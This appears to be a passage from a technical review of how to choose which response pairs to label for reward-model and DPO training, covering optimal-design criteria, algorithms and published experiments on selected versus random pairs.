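Path designs save the most labels when the scores are far apart. For four responses, Kahle and colleagues find that dividing labels equally among all six pairs takes up to twice as many labels as the best path. In simulations by Röttger and colleagues, people chose the best of three options from a set of six. Dividing labels equally among the sets of three was 99% efficient on average when the standard deviation of the scores was 0.5, but 54% efficient when it was 2. Between those two settings, the number of different sets of three in the optimal designs fell from about 20 to about six.

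When the scores are close together, covering the pairs unevenly loses more efficiency than comparing every pair equally often. Röttger and colleagues also analysed 633 cricket matches between the 13 teams of the Indian Premier League, treating each match as a comparison. The actual schedule was 78% efficient for estimating the teams' strengths, while a schedule with the same number of matches for every pair of teams would have been 99% efficient.

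A serious drawback of a path is that its comparisons cannot be used to check the model. Each pair on the path determines one gap between scores, so some set of scores fits the observed splits perfectly, whatever they are. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the first response to the second, and 73% prefer the second to the third. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 88% prefer the first to the third. If most raters prefer the third, a developer who never asked about that pair will not find out. Smith's warning about fertilizer trials applies here, and the risk is greater when raters disagree about what makes a response good.

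A developer can partly guard against errors in the model by collecting some labels on pairs that the criterion would leave out. In the three-response example with a gap of 2, giving 10% of the labels to the pair of extreme responses reduces the efficiency to 93%. That loss seems reasonable when nobody has yet tested the model on the raters who will provide the labels.

### Computing a design

Formulas like these exist only for small cases, so developers usually need an algorithm. The Frank–Wolfe method starts with any design that can estimate all the weights, computes g_i for every candidate, and moves some of the labels to the comparison with the largest value. It repeats this until the largest g_i is close to d. For D-optimality, the best fraction to move is

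$$\alpha = \frac{g_i - d}{d\,(g_i - 1)}.$$

If three responses are equally good and two of the pairs start with half the labels each, the unlabelled pair has g = 4 and d is 2, so α is 1/3. Moving a third of the labels to the unlabelled pair gives every pair one third, which is the optimum, so the algorithm needs only one step. Larger problems take many steps. Multiplicative algorithms instead change all the shares at once, for example by multiplying each share by g_i/d. Harman and Benková chose an algorithm of this family for designs with two limits because it is simple, needs little memory and improves the design at every step.

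The resulting shares still have to become whole numbers of labels. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, who learn electricity customers' costs from pairwise choices, set aside d(d+1)/2 labels, divide the others according to the optimal shares, and round every number up. The labels set aside cover the rounding. With K labels in total, the worst prediction variance is then at most

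$$\frac{d}{K - d(d+1)/2},$$

compared with d/K for a design that needs no rounding. For nine responses with separate scores, d is 8 and the method sets aside 36 labels, so with 1,000 labels the bound rises by less than 4%. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, it doubles. With 4,096 features, the method would have to set aside 8.4 million labels, so the guarantee is useless for any ordinary budget.

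Greedy selection avoids rounding because it adds one whole label at a time. Let Σ be the current approximate covariance of the weights. By the matrix determinant lemma, a label on comparison i multiplies the determinant of the total information matrix by

$$1 + v_i\, z_i^{\top}\Sigma z_i,$$

so the developer picks the comparison for which this factor is largest. The logarithm of the factor is twice the approximate expected information gain, so greedy D-optimal selection and selection by that approximation choose the same comparisons. After each choice, a short formula updates Σ without inverting a matrix:

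$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - \frac{v_i\, \Sigma z_i z_i^{\top} \Sigma}{1 + v_i\, z_i^{\top}\Sigma z_i}.$$

The update makes near-duplicates less likely to be chosen. If vzᵀΣz is 3 for some comparison, the first label on it multiplies the determinant by 4. That label also lowers vzᵀΣz to 3/4, so a second label multiplies the determinant by only 1.75. Stanford's slides give a similar formula for A-optimality, in which a label reduces the total variance by vzᵀΣ²z/(1 + vzᵀΣz).

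Greedy selection needs a starting value for Σ, because the information matrix has no inverse before any labels are collected. A prior distribution over the weights provides that value. Huan and colleagues point out that criteria with a prior work even when there are fewer comparisons than weights, which is common with thousands of features. The result then depends partly on the prior. Choosing the best label to collect at each step also does not guarantee the best set overall.

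### One-shot, batch and sequential designs

A one-shot design fixes all the comparisons before any labels arrive, so the developer must guess every v_i. A simple guess is that all responses are equally good. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, a 2019 paper on options described by several attributes, notes that the Bradley–Terry information matrix is then the same as that of a linear model, for which much of the classical theory was developed. Landolt and colleagues also leave v_i out of their design, but account for it in their error bound through a factor that grows as choices become more predictable. That factor is 4 if every choice is even and about 100 if some are as lopsided as 99 to 1.

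In a batch design, the developer chooses new comparisons only after every few hundred or few thousand labels. Kahle and colleagues suggest a two-stage version, in which a small screening experiment shows roughly where the scores lie and the developer then uses the design that is optimal there. Picking the candidates with the highest individual values would fill a batch with near-duplicates. Greedy selection avoids this by updating Σ after every choice. The developer can do this before raters see any of the comparisons, because the determinant lemma uses predicted probabilities instead of labels.

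A sequential design adapts after every label, and how much this helps depends on the spread of the scores. Early results would not help the farmer with the straight-line yield, because the best design is the same whatever the slope. For preference data, the best design depends on the raters' answers through v_i, which is 0.25 for an even split and falls only to 0.24 for a 60–40 split, but is less than 0.05 for a 95–5 split. Adaptation therefore helps mainly by identifying lopsided comparisons before they use up much of the budget.

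Huan and colleagues describe fully sequential planning methods, which also take into account what later experiments could reveal when choosing each one. A comparison with a modest immediate gain may therefore come first if its answer would greatly improve later choices. However, the number of possible sequences of choices and answers grows very fast. With ten candidate comparisons and five labels left to collect, there are already 3.2 million.

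## Pair selection for reward models and policies

To use these criteria for a language model, a developer first has to express every comparison as a feature difference z. The features usually come from the model itself. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer uses to predict the next word. The developer removes that layer, runs each prompt x and response y through the rest of the network, and keeps the list of numbers at the end of the response, written φ(x, y). The response's score is the weighted sum θᵀφ(x, y), and z is φ(x, A) − φ(x, B).

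### Frozen features

The criteria apply directly if the features are frozen, meaning that fitting changes only θ. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives another reason to freeze them: training the whole network can distort the features, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of choosing better comparisons.

Developers often train the whole network. The features then change during training, so a set of comparisons that covers every direction at the planning stage may leave gaps later. A linear score also misses preferences that depend on combinations of features. If raters want long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones, a single weight on length cannot express that. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) handles this by multiplying every feature of the question by every feature of the answer. It first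 compresses 768 features to ten or six to keep the number of products manageable. Two answers that differ only in what the compression discards have a z of zero, so no design would select them for labeling.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) selects comparisons without assuming that rewards are linear. It uses the language model itself as the reward model, so the selection depends on the model being trained.

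### Designs without p(1−p)

The method of Mukherjee and colleagues, called Dope, selects questions, and raters rank all the answers to each selected question. Every ranking covers several pairs at once, so the design adds up the contributions of all pairs of answers j and k to question i:

$$V(w) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{j<k} z_{ijk}\, z_{ijk}^{\top}.$$

Dope maximizes the determinant of V. Mukherjee and colleagues extended the equivalence theorem from single comparisons to lists, so the same design also minimizes the largest total prediction variance of any list, where the total is the sum over the list's pairs.

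In one of their examples, choosing questions at random works badly. The same can happen with response pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the two responses differ only in length in 999 of them and only in accuracy in the other. Random sampling gives the accuracy pair about one label in 1,000, while a D-optimal design gives it half. If raters are equally divided on every pair, random sampling needs about 16 times as many labels to reach the same determinant of the information matrix.

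With two answers per question, V is the information matrix of the previous section without the factor v = p(1−p). Mukherjee and colleagues leave out v because it depends on the unknown θ. They assume that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1, so no score difference exceeds 2, and they replace v with a constant lower bound. They can therefore compute the design before collecting any labels.

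Under that assumption, v lies between 0.105 and 0.25 for pairs, so a design that ignores v never needs more than about 2.4 times as many labels as the D-optimal one. If raters agree 99% of the time on some comparisons, the limit rises to about 25 times. The actual increase is usually smaller. For three responses without shared features, a design that ignores v splits the labels equally among the three pairs, which was 77% efficient when neighbouring scores were 2 apart.

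Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a simulation comparing Dope with the optimal solution, which requires the true θ. The maximum prediction error was 15.79 with Dope and 9.22 with the optimal solution. The number of wrongly ordered pairs per list differed much less, at 0.107 with Dope and 0.092 with the optimal solution. Four designs that replaced θ with an estimate were not clearly better than Dope. Their maximum errors were between 19.75 and 100.39, although two of them ordered slightly more pairs correctly than Dope did.

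On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public collection of ranked chatbot answers, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the best alternative selection method's results with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, it needed 300 labels instead of 1,000. However, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted θ to the real data and then simulated all the labels from the fitted model. The savings therefore apply to raters who follow the assumed model exactly and whose preferences depend only on its 100 or 36 features.

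*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar design for pairs, called ODPO. It also uses zzᵀ without v and assumes that θ and the features have length at most 1. Its measure of success is closer to how developers use a reward model. The reward model picks a response for each prompt, and ODPO aims to keep small the largest gap, across prompts, between the true score of that response and that of the best one available.

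Scheid and colleagues prove that with T labels and d features, the shortfall is at most proportional to d/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method can guarantee a better rate. However, the upper bound is more than 17,000 times the lower bound. The shortfall cannot exceed 2, but with 128 features the upper bound falls below 2 only after about 55 million labels. The result supports the design's rate of improvement, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many labels to buy.

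Their work also shows that it helps to have all the candidates before choosing. If prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must pick a pair for each before seeing the next, there are some sequences of prompts on which every possible method fails.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that designs built on zzᵀ alone are "not guaranteed to be optimal". Its own D-optimal design keeps the factor p(1−p), estimates it from the labels, and selects the rater along with the comparison.

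### D-optimal design for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so it is less obvious what θ and z should be. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this by assuming that the policy is log-linear in frozen last-layer features, meaning that π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(x, y)). The log of the ratio between the probabilities of A and B is then θᵀz, and the DPO formula becomes

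$$p = \sigma\!\left(\tau\,\theta^{\top}z - \tau \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right).$$

The second term does not depend on θ, so the information in one label is τ²p(1−p)zzᵀ. Apart from the constant τ², this is the familiar formula, and the reference policy affects only p.

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the two terms cancel and p is 0.5 for every comparison, no matter how much raters would agree on it. A first design based on the starting policy therefore treats every v as 0.25, which again amounts to guessing too low a weight.

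Kveton and colleagues developed two algorithms. ADPO chooses which comparisons to send to raters. ADPO+ uses existing labels to choose a better subset, which is useful when a developer has more labelled comparisons than it can train on. For both, the error in the predicted log-odds shrinks like d/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Kveton and colleagues assume that each prompt gets at most one label. A developer therefore cannot use half its labels on a single informative comparison, as in the accuracy example, so the proof also requires sufficiently diverse prompts and responses.

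Delivery schedules limit how often such algorithms can use new labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by applying D-optimal selection within batches. The number of batches grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so each doubling of the labels adds roughly the same number of batches.

### Getting every pair in the right order

The ideal design in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, which minimizes the largest ratio of standard error to score difference, depends on θ, so the paper approximates it in stages:

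1. A warm-up batch, chosen by G-optimality, provides a first estimate of θ.
2. In each round, the algorithm designs a batch that reduces the error on pairs whose order is still open. It then drops every pair whose estimated score difference exceeds a threshold, and halves the threshold.
3. When no pairs are left, raters label all the comparisons from these rounds a second time, and the final estimate uses only the new labels.

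The third stage roughly doubles the labeling cost. It is included because the confidence bound used in the proof holds only if the comparisons were chosen independently of the labels used in the estimate.

With probability 1 − δ, the final estimate orders every pair correctly. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the main term in the number of labels is

$$\rho^{*} = \min_w \max_i \frac{z_i^{\top} M(w)^{-1} z_i}{(z_i^{\top}\theta)^2}.$$

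This number is small if all score differences are large, and it grows as the smallest difference shrinks. The paper also proves a lower bound for any method that is reliable for every θ. ρ* is at most 1/(8κ) times the corresponding quantity in that bound, where κ is p(1−p) for the most lopsided pair. That factor is 1.4 if the most lopsided pair is 90 to 10, and 12.6 if it is 99 to 1.

The paper calls this the first guarantee of its kind for active preference learning that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. That claim needs some qualification, because *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* gives a bound of about d²/Δ² on the number of labels, where Δ is the gap between better and worse responses. That bound applies to choosing good responses, though, not to ordering every pair.

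The full algorithm, in the form covered by the proof, needs far too many labels to be practical. In the paper's simulation, with 100 comparisons and 15 features, the warm-up formula requires more than six million labels at 95% confidence, but the version the researchers ran used 75.

They also propose a simple greedy rule. It keeps a confidence interval for each score difference and labels the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. Suppose there are 100 pairs that share no features. The score difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the other. A G-optimal method keeps labelling all the pairs about equally often until it can tell which response in the hardest pair scores higher, which takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. Both figures omit constants and logarithms,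 and the advantage is this large only because labels on one pair give no information about the others.

The researchers tested the greedy rule on Anthropic-HH in batches of 50 labels, using frozen features from Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Over 50 runs, the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little afterward.

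In another test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule outperformed all five alternatives at every budget, but its lead over D-optimal selection was fairly small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The paper leaves open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it.

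### Weighting errors by their effect on the policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to maximize the quality of the final policy. In their setting, the developer generates many responses to each prompt, since generating text is cheap, then pays for labels on only some of the pairs and uses those labels to train the policy with DPO. They measure the policy's quality by J, the expected true score minus τ times the divergence from the reference policy.

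The derivation has three steps. First, write π* for the policy that maximizes J. The loss from using another policy π is exactly

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi) = \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})\big].$$

The developer therefore loses value only to the extent that the trained policy gives responses with different probabilities from the best policy.

Second, let Δ be the error in θ. For small errors and a log-linear policy, the divergence is about half of ΔᵀIΔ, where

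$$I = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}(\phi(x,y))\big].$$

I is the policy's Fisher information. It measures how much the features vary among the policy's responses to the same prompt. If all likely responses are equally polite, a wrong weight on politeness hardly changes which response the policy gives, so the error does almost no harm.

Third, the choice of pairs determines the likely size of Δ in each direction. Let Σ be the average of τ²zzᵀ over the labelled pairs. With n labels, the covariance of Δ is roughly proportional to Σ⁺/n. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but leaves out directions that no comparison can reveal. The expected loss is then roughly proportional to

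$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{+}\big).$$

A small example shows how this differs from the standard criteria. Suppose each available comparison isolates either accuracy or politeness, with a feature difference of 1, and the policy's responses have a variance of 9 in accuracy and 1 in politeness. If accuracy gets a share a of the labels, the trace is proportional to 9/a + 1/(1−a). The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so three quarters of the labels should go to accuracy, which gives 16. A D-optimal design divides the labels equally, which gives 20, so it needs 25% more labels to reach the same loss. A nine-to-one split, in proportion to the variances themselves, also gives 20.

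Han and colleagues prove that the trace bounds the loss from above and below. With enough labels, the DPO policy's loss is very likely at most a constant times tr(IΣ⁺)/n. No method of estimating a policy from the same labels can have a loss, averaged over a prior distribution of θ, below τ/2 times the average trace divided by n. Replacing DPO with a better estimator therefore cannot make up for a bad choice of pairs.

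The theorem makes the trace a sensible criterion but does not show that minimizing it is exactly optimal. The upper and lower bounds depend on the trace and n in the same way, but their constants differ. For log-linear policies, the constant in the upper bound grows with the number of features and with 1/α², where α is a lower limit on p(1−p). With 128 features, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the upper bound is at least 256,000 times the lower one. Σ also leaves out p(1−p), as Dope and ODPO do, so the design with the smallest trace may not give the best policy when some comparisons are very lopsided.

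### A design before the first label

The trace depends on the best policy, which the developer doesn't know. Han and colleagues replace it with the reference policy and compute the whole design before collecting any labels. If the best policy is close enough to the reference policy, the resulting trace is within a constant factor of the minimum, and that factor approaches 1 as the two policies get closer. The approach therefore best suits training that changes the policy only a little. If training makes the policy give responses it rarely gave before, the weights in I may be badly out of date.

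For a real language model, the calculation requires several approximations. Han and colleagues take features from the reference model and fit θ so that θᵀφ approximates the model's log-probabilities. They use this fit to compute I, then find the best shares with the Frank–Wolfe method and draw pairs in those shares.

In simulations where the assumptions hold, the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as one based on the true best policy. Sampling response pairs from the reference policy did poorly, even though it concentrates on the model's most common responses. The square-root rule suggests that this is partly because sampling in proportion to importance gives too few labels to less common responses.

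Another simulation compared the design with earlier methods, using 200 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and 12 features. The design's average loss was 4–44% smaller than Dope's, depending on the budget. If loss is inversely proportional to the number of labels, Dope would need 4–79% more labels to match the design's loss. The design's loss was also 58–61% smaller than ActiveDPO's when ActiveDPO had to choose all its comparisons in one batch. This restriction puts ActiveDPO at a disadvantage because it normally uses earlier labels to choose later comparisons.

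Han and colleagues next trained GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as a proxy for human preferences. In one version, they selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In the other, they selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each of 175 prompts with eight responses. They trained policies with seven values of τ and plotted the classifier's score against the divergence from the reference policy. The selected comparisons gave a better trade-off than the baseline in both versions, over 30 independent runs of the first and 80 of the second. The baseline took the first 175 comparisons or the first two responses to each prompt, which amounts to a random choice because the prompts and responses came in random order.

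In the last experiment, which used human labels, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic-HH. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared the model's responses with those the original raters had preferred. The model trained on selected comparisons won more often at both percentages and at all three settings for the randomness of its responses.

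This result is harder to interpret because the baseline used the first pairs in the pool rather than a random sample. Anthropic-HH contains both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If the file groups them by type, its first half has a different mix from the whole, and a random sample might have beaten the baseline too. Each win rate also comes from only 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, and the three randomness settings reuse the same trained models. On the other hand, the setup makes it hard for any selection method to beat the baseline by much, because at a budget of 60%, the two training sets would share about 60% of their comparisons if the design's choices were unrelated to the order of the file.

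### When a precise reward and a good policy need different pairs

A reward model needs to be precise in every direction if it will be used to rank any two responses, including bad ones, but if it will only be used to train a single policy, it needs precision only where that affects what the policy writes. Suppose one prompt has a good answer, a poor one and a terrible one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* counts it as a failure if the reward model ranks the terrible answer above the poor one. But if the best policy almost never gives either answer, the trace criterion gives that mistake almost no weight, and it is better to collect labels for other pairs.

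The most useful comparisons for a policy are not always between its best responses. Scheid and colleagues point out that comparing two excellent responses with nearly the same features reveals little about θ. Comparing an excellent response with a mediocre one may reveal more about the features that determine how often the policy gives the excellent one.

Another difference is that DPO also uses each label as a training example. All the designs in this section assume that training finds the θ that fits the labels best, but developers often stop after one pass through the data, before the policy reaches that fit. At the start of DPO, when p is 0.5 for every comparison, a label changes θ in proportion to +z if the rater chose A and −z if the rater chose B. If a share q of raters prefers A, the average change is proportional to (q − ½)z. At 99% agreement, nearly every label moves θ in the same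 direction. At an even split, the changes cancel out on average, even though each label provides the most information possible for a given z.

Pairs with a clear winner may therefore work better for short training, although an information criterion would rarely select them. Melikidze and colleagues include two new selection methods, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB, that select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

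## Selected pairs against random pairs

A design can be optimal by its own formula and still save no labels in practice. Two tests from 2026 seem to conflict on whether choosing pairs is worthwhile. In one, at Google DeepMind, an algorithm that chose its pairs matched ordinary training with a tenth of the labels. In the other, random pairs did about as well as chosen ones and took a twentieth of the time. Both results could be right, because the tests differ in many other ways.

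### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects all labels on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic training repeats that process after every 25,600 labels, with new responses from the latest policy.
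- Online training adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration is online training that also chooses which pairs to label.

To choose response pairs, the last procedure has to estimate how uncertain the reward model is. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 pairs of small networks to the model. In each pair, one network keeps its random starting weights and the other learns from the labels. Each pair adds its own correction to the main score, which gives 100 scores for every response. These scores converge for kinds of responses that the labels cover well and stay apart elsewhere, so their spread measures reducible uncertainty. The extra networks add well under 5% to the model's parameters.

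For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 opinions implies a probability that the first response in a pair wins, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose probabilities vary most. Like the expected information gain, this variance is zero for a pair that is known to be even. In one example, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

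This rule is close to the criteria of optimal design. With a linear score and little remaining uncertainty,

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\, z^{\top}\Sigma z,$$

whereas the expected information gain is proportional to p(1−p)zᵀΣz. The extra factor of p(1−p) favours more even pairs. With a single feature, the rule's preferred comparison is one that 82% of raters agree on, instead of 92%.

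With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training with 200,000. The labels were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, scored both responses, and a random draw from the Bradley–Terry probability decided the winner. The same reward model judged the finished policies. It is much larger than the Gemma model, so its preferences are probably too complex for the smaller model to copy exactly, which makes the test harder. But the simulated labels follow the assumed response model perfectly and come from one consistent source, unlike labels from any group of human raters.

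The tenfold figure also combines two changes, because offline training neither chooses its pairs nor learns from the improved policy's responses. The plain online procedure makes only the second change, since it requests labels for two random responses out of the same 16. It also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and the choice of pairs each bring very large gains, but they show the split only as curves, without numbers. A developer who already trains online should therefore expect less than a tenfold saving from choosing pairs. The online procedures also needed a small constant added to the training signal, without which performance eventually fell sharply.

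Few developers can collect labels from people this way, because updating after every 64 labels means more than 300 rounds for 20,000 labels.

The most striking number in the paper is a projected 1,000-fold gain: a million labels with the new algorithm would match a billion with offline training. To get it, Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each procedure, where n is the number of labels, and extended both curves. The offline experiments stop at 200,000 labels, so that curve has to hold over a further 5,000-fold increase. The projected gain grows as a power of n that depends on the ratio of the two fitted exponents b. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both procedures would eventually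 win every comparison. The tenfold gain is a measurement, at least for simulated labels, but the 1,000-fold gain is a guess about the shape of two curves.

### No consistent gain in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares selection with random sampling in online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and a judge labels some of the pairs. The experiments used four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Six models served as judges, from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. In each run, one judge both labeled the pairs and measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

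Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random sampling was ahead in all six combinations. The largest of those gaps, 85% against 66%, was for Qwen3-1.7B on the harmlessness prompts.

Selecting pairs also made each cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy take 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of nine. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra three minutes cost about 20 cents. That is very little when raters supply the labels, but a lot when a small reward model supplies them almost for free. Lin et al. make the same argument in defence of their own computationally intensive method.

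Selection did seem to help in one respect. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness prompts with random pairs, its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver, a safety reward model, as judge and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, accuracy barely changed. Each average covers only three runs, however, and results varied widely between runs. The spread in the Beaver case is about what would result if one run had lost nearly 30 points and the other two almost none.

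The full results make it doubtful that selection reliably prevents such collapses. Selection also prevented them in some runs of Llama-3.2-3B. But on general instructions with DeBERTa as judge, that model collapsed with selected pairs and not with random ones, and with another judge, Gemma-2B collapsed with both kinds of pairs. With three runs per combination, luck could explain much of this.

The collapses also show that a high win rate can mean little when the model that labelled the data also grades the result. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still gave the policy a win rate above 70% against its starting point.

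The one selection rule in these experiments first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in predicted score. Optimal design would not recommend this rule, because the labels on such pairs carry little information if the predictions are right. Lin et al. tested an earlier method on which the rule is modelled, and found that it did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that pairs with large predicted differences are useful at first, because some of the predictions are wrong and the labels correct them, but less useful later, when the predictions are mostly right and the labels only confirm them.

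### Rules based on uncertainty

Rules that measure what the reward model has yet to learn have done better. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models of two to eight billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round, each rule selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000, and existing reward models labeled them. D-optimal selection on the features of the reward model's last layer gave the best results and varied least between runs, whether or not the calculation included labels already collected. Smaller batches worked better, presumably because the estimates of p were more up to date.

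One of the rules that did worse maximized the determinant of the summed zzᵀ without the factor p(1−p), much as Dope does for rankings. Its worse results suggest that including p(1−p) helps, even though the estimates come from an imperfect reward model. However, Shen and colleagues measured only how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was, and did not train a policy.

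Lin et al. did train policies in their tests of ActiveDPO. ActiveDPO represents each response by its gradient instead of by fixed features. The gradient describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change to raise the response's score. ActiveDPO picks the pair whose gradients differ most in directions that earlier choices have not covered, which amounts to greedy D-optimal selection without the p(1−p) weight. A full gradient has one number for every model parameter, so Lin et al. compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and the rule would otherwise favour them.

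Lin et al. tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, each method selected 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs, and a reward model trained on human labels judged them. Policies trained on ActiveDPO's pairs generally received higher rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs from two other selection methods, though the lead had almost disappeared by the last round of one test. Lin et al. add that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models. If that holds at the size of commercial systems, results from models with a few billion parameters overstate what a large developer would gain.

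In another of their experiments, they fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-2B on separate sets of examples, then trained each version on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. Preference data selected for the current model may therefore work poorly for its successor, so a developer who plans to reuse a dataset has a reason to collect at least part of it at random.

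The closest counterexample to *Random Is Hard to Beat* is *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), which also used online DPO, small models and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Several reward models vote on the best of 20 responses to each prompt. If they mostly agree, they supply the label themselves. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the expensive source of labels, which was another reward model in the experiments. On models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO achieved higher win rates than online DPO without selection when both were allowed the same number of labels from the expensive source, up to 30,000. Since AERO also trains on labels from the voting models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs.

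### How far apart the two responses should be

Researchers also disagree about how different in quality the two responses should be. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 17 open models, had a language model score them from 0 to 9, and used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs built from the scores. They recommend high-scoring pairs whose responses are two or three points apart. Choosing pairs this way, and also mixing responses from the model in training with responses from other models, raised the average benchmark result by 2.5 points.

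Some other results favour larger gaps, and some favour smaller ones. Melikidze and colleagues got good results with methods that select pairs with a large predicted gap. AERO discards pairs whose predictions from its reward models are close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%. He and colleagues also found that the best prompts were those on which different models' responses received similar scores, which favours smaller gaps.

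Part of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. He and colleagues chose pairs after a model had scored every response, so their margin filters existing labels and doesn't reduce the number needed. A developer deciding which labels to buy has only a predicted margin, which may be wrong. The best margin should also depend on how noisy the scores are. If a judge's scores are off by a point or so, a one-point gap will often put the worse response first, while a six-point gap mostly trains the policy to do what it already does. A more reliable judge would make smaller gaps useful. Two or three points on one model's scale is therefore unlikely to be the right margin for human labels.

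### Contrasts that no candidate contains

All these rules select pairs from responses that a model has already written. If the two responses in every candidate pair are equal in some quality, the labels cannot show how much raters value it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters who would have preferred a religious one can't show it.

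To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared what people choose with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and picked the best of four responses. One was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. In most sets, the other three represented the two ends and the middle of one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

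- Traditional values stress religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and individual choice.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress autonomy, diversity and participation.

People's choices varied widely within every country, in a similar pattern across countries. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o place the responses on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

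The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default response, so the 41% figure does not mean that the other 59% dislike what models write. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually resembled one end of a scale, which gave that end two chances to be chosen. With the defaults included, preferences shift toward self-expression, though a sizable minority in every country still leans toward survival values. The survey is good evidence that preferences vary much more than responses do, but weaker evidence about how many people the usual responses fail to satisfy.

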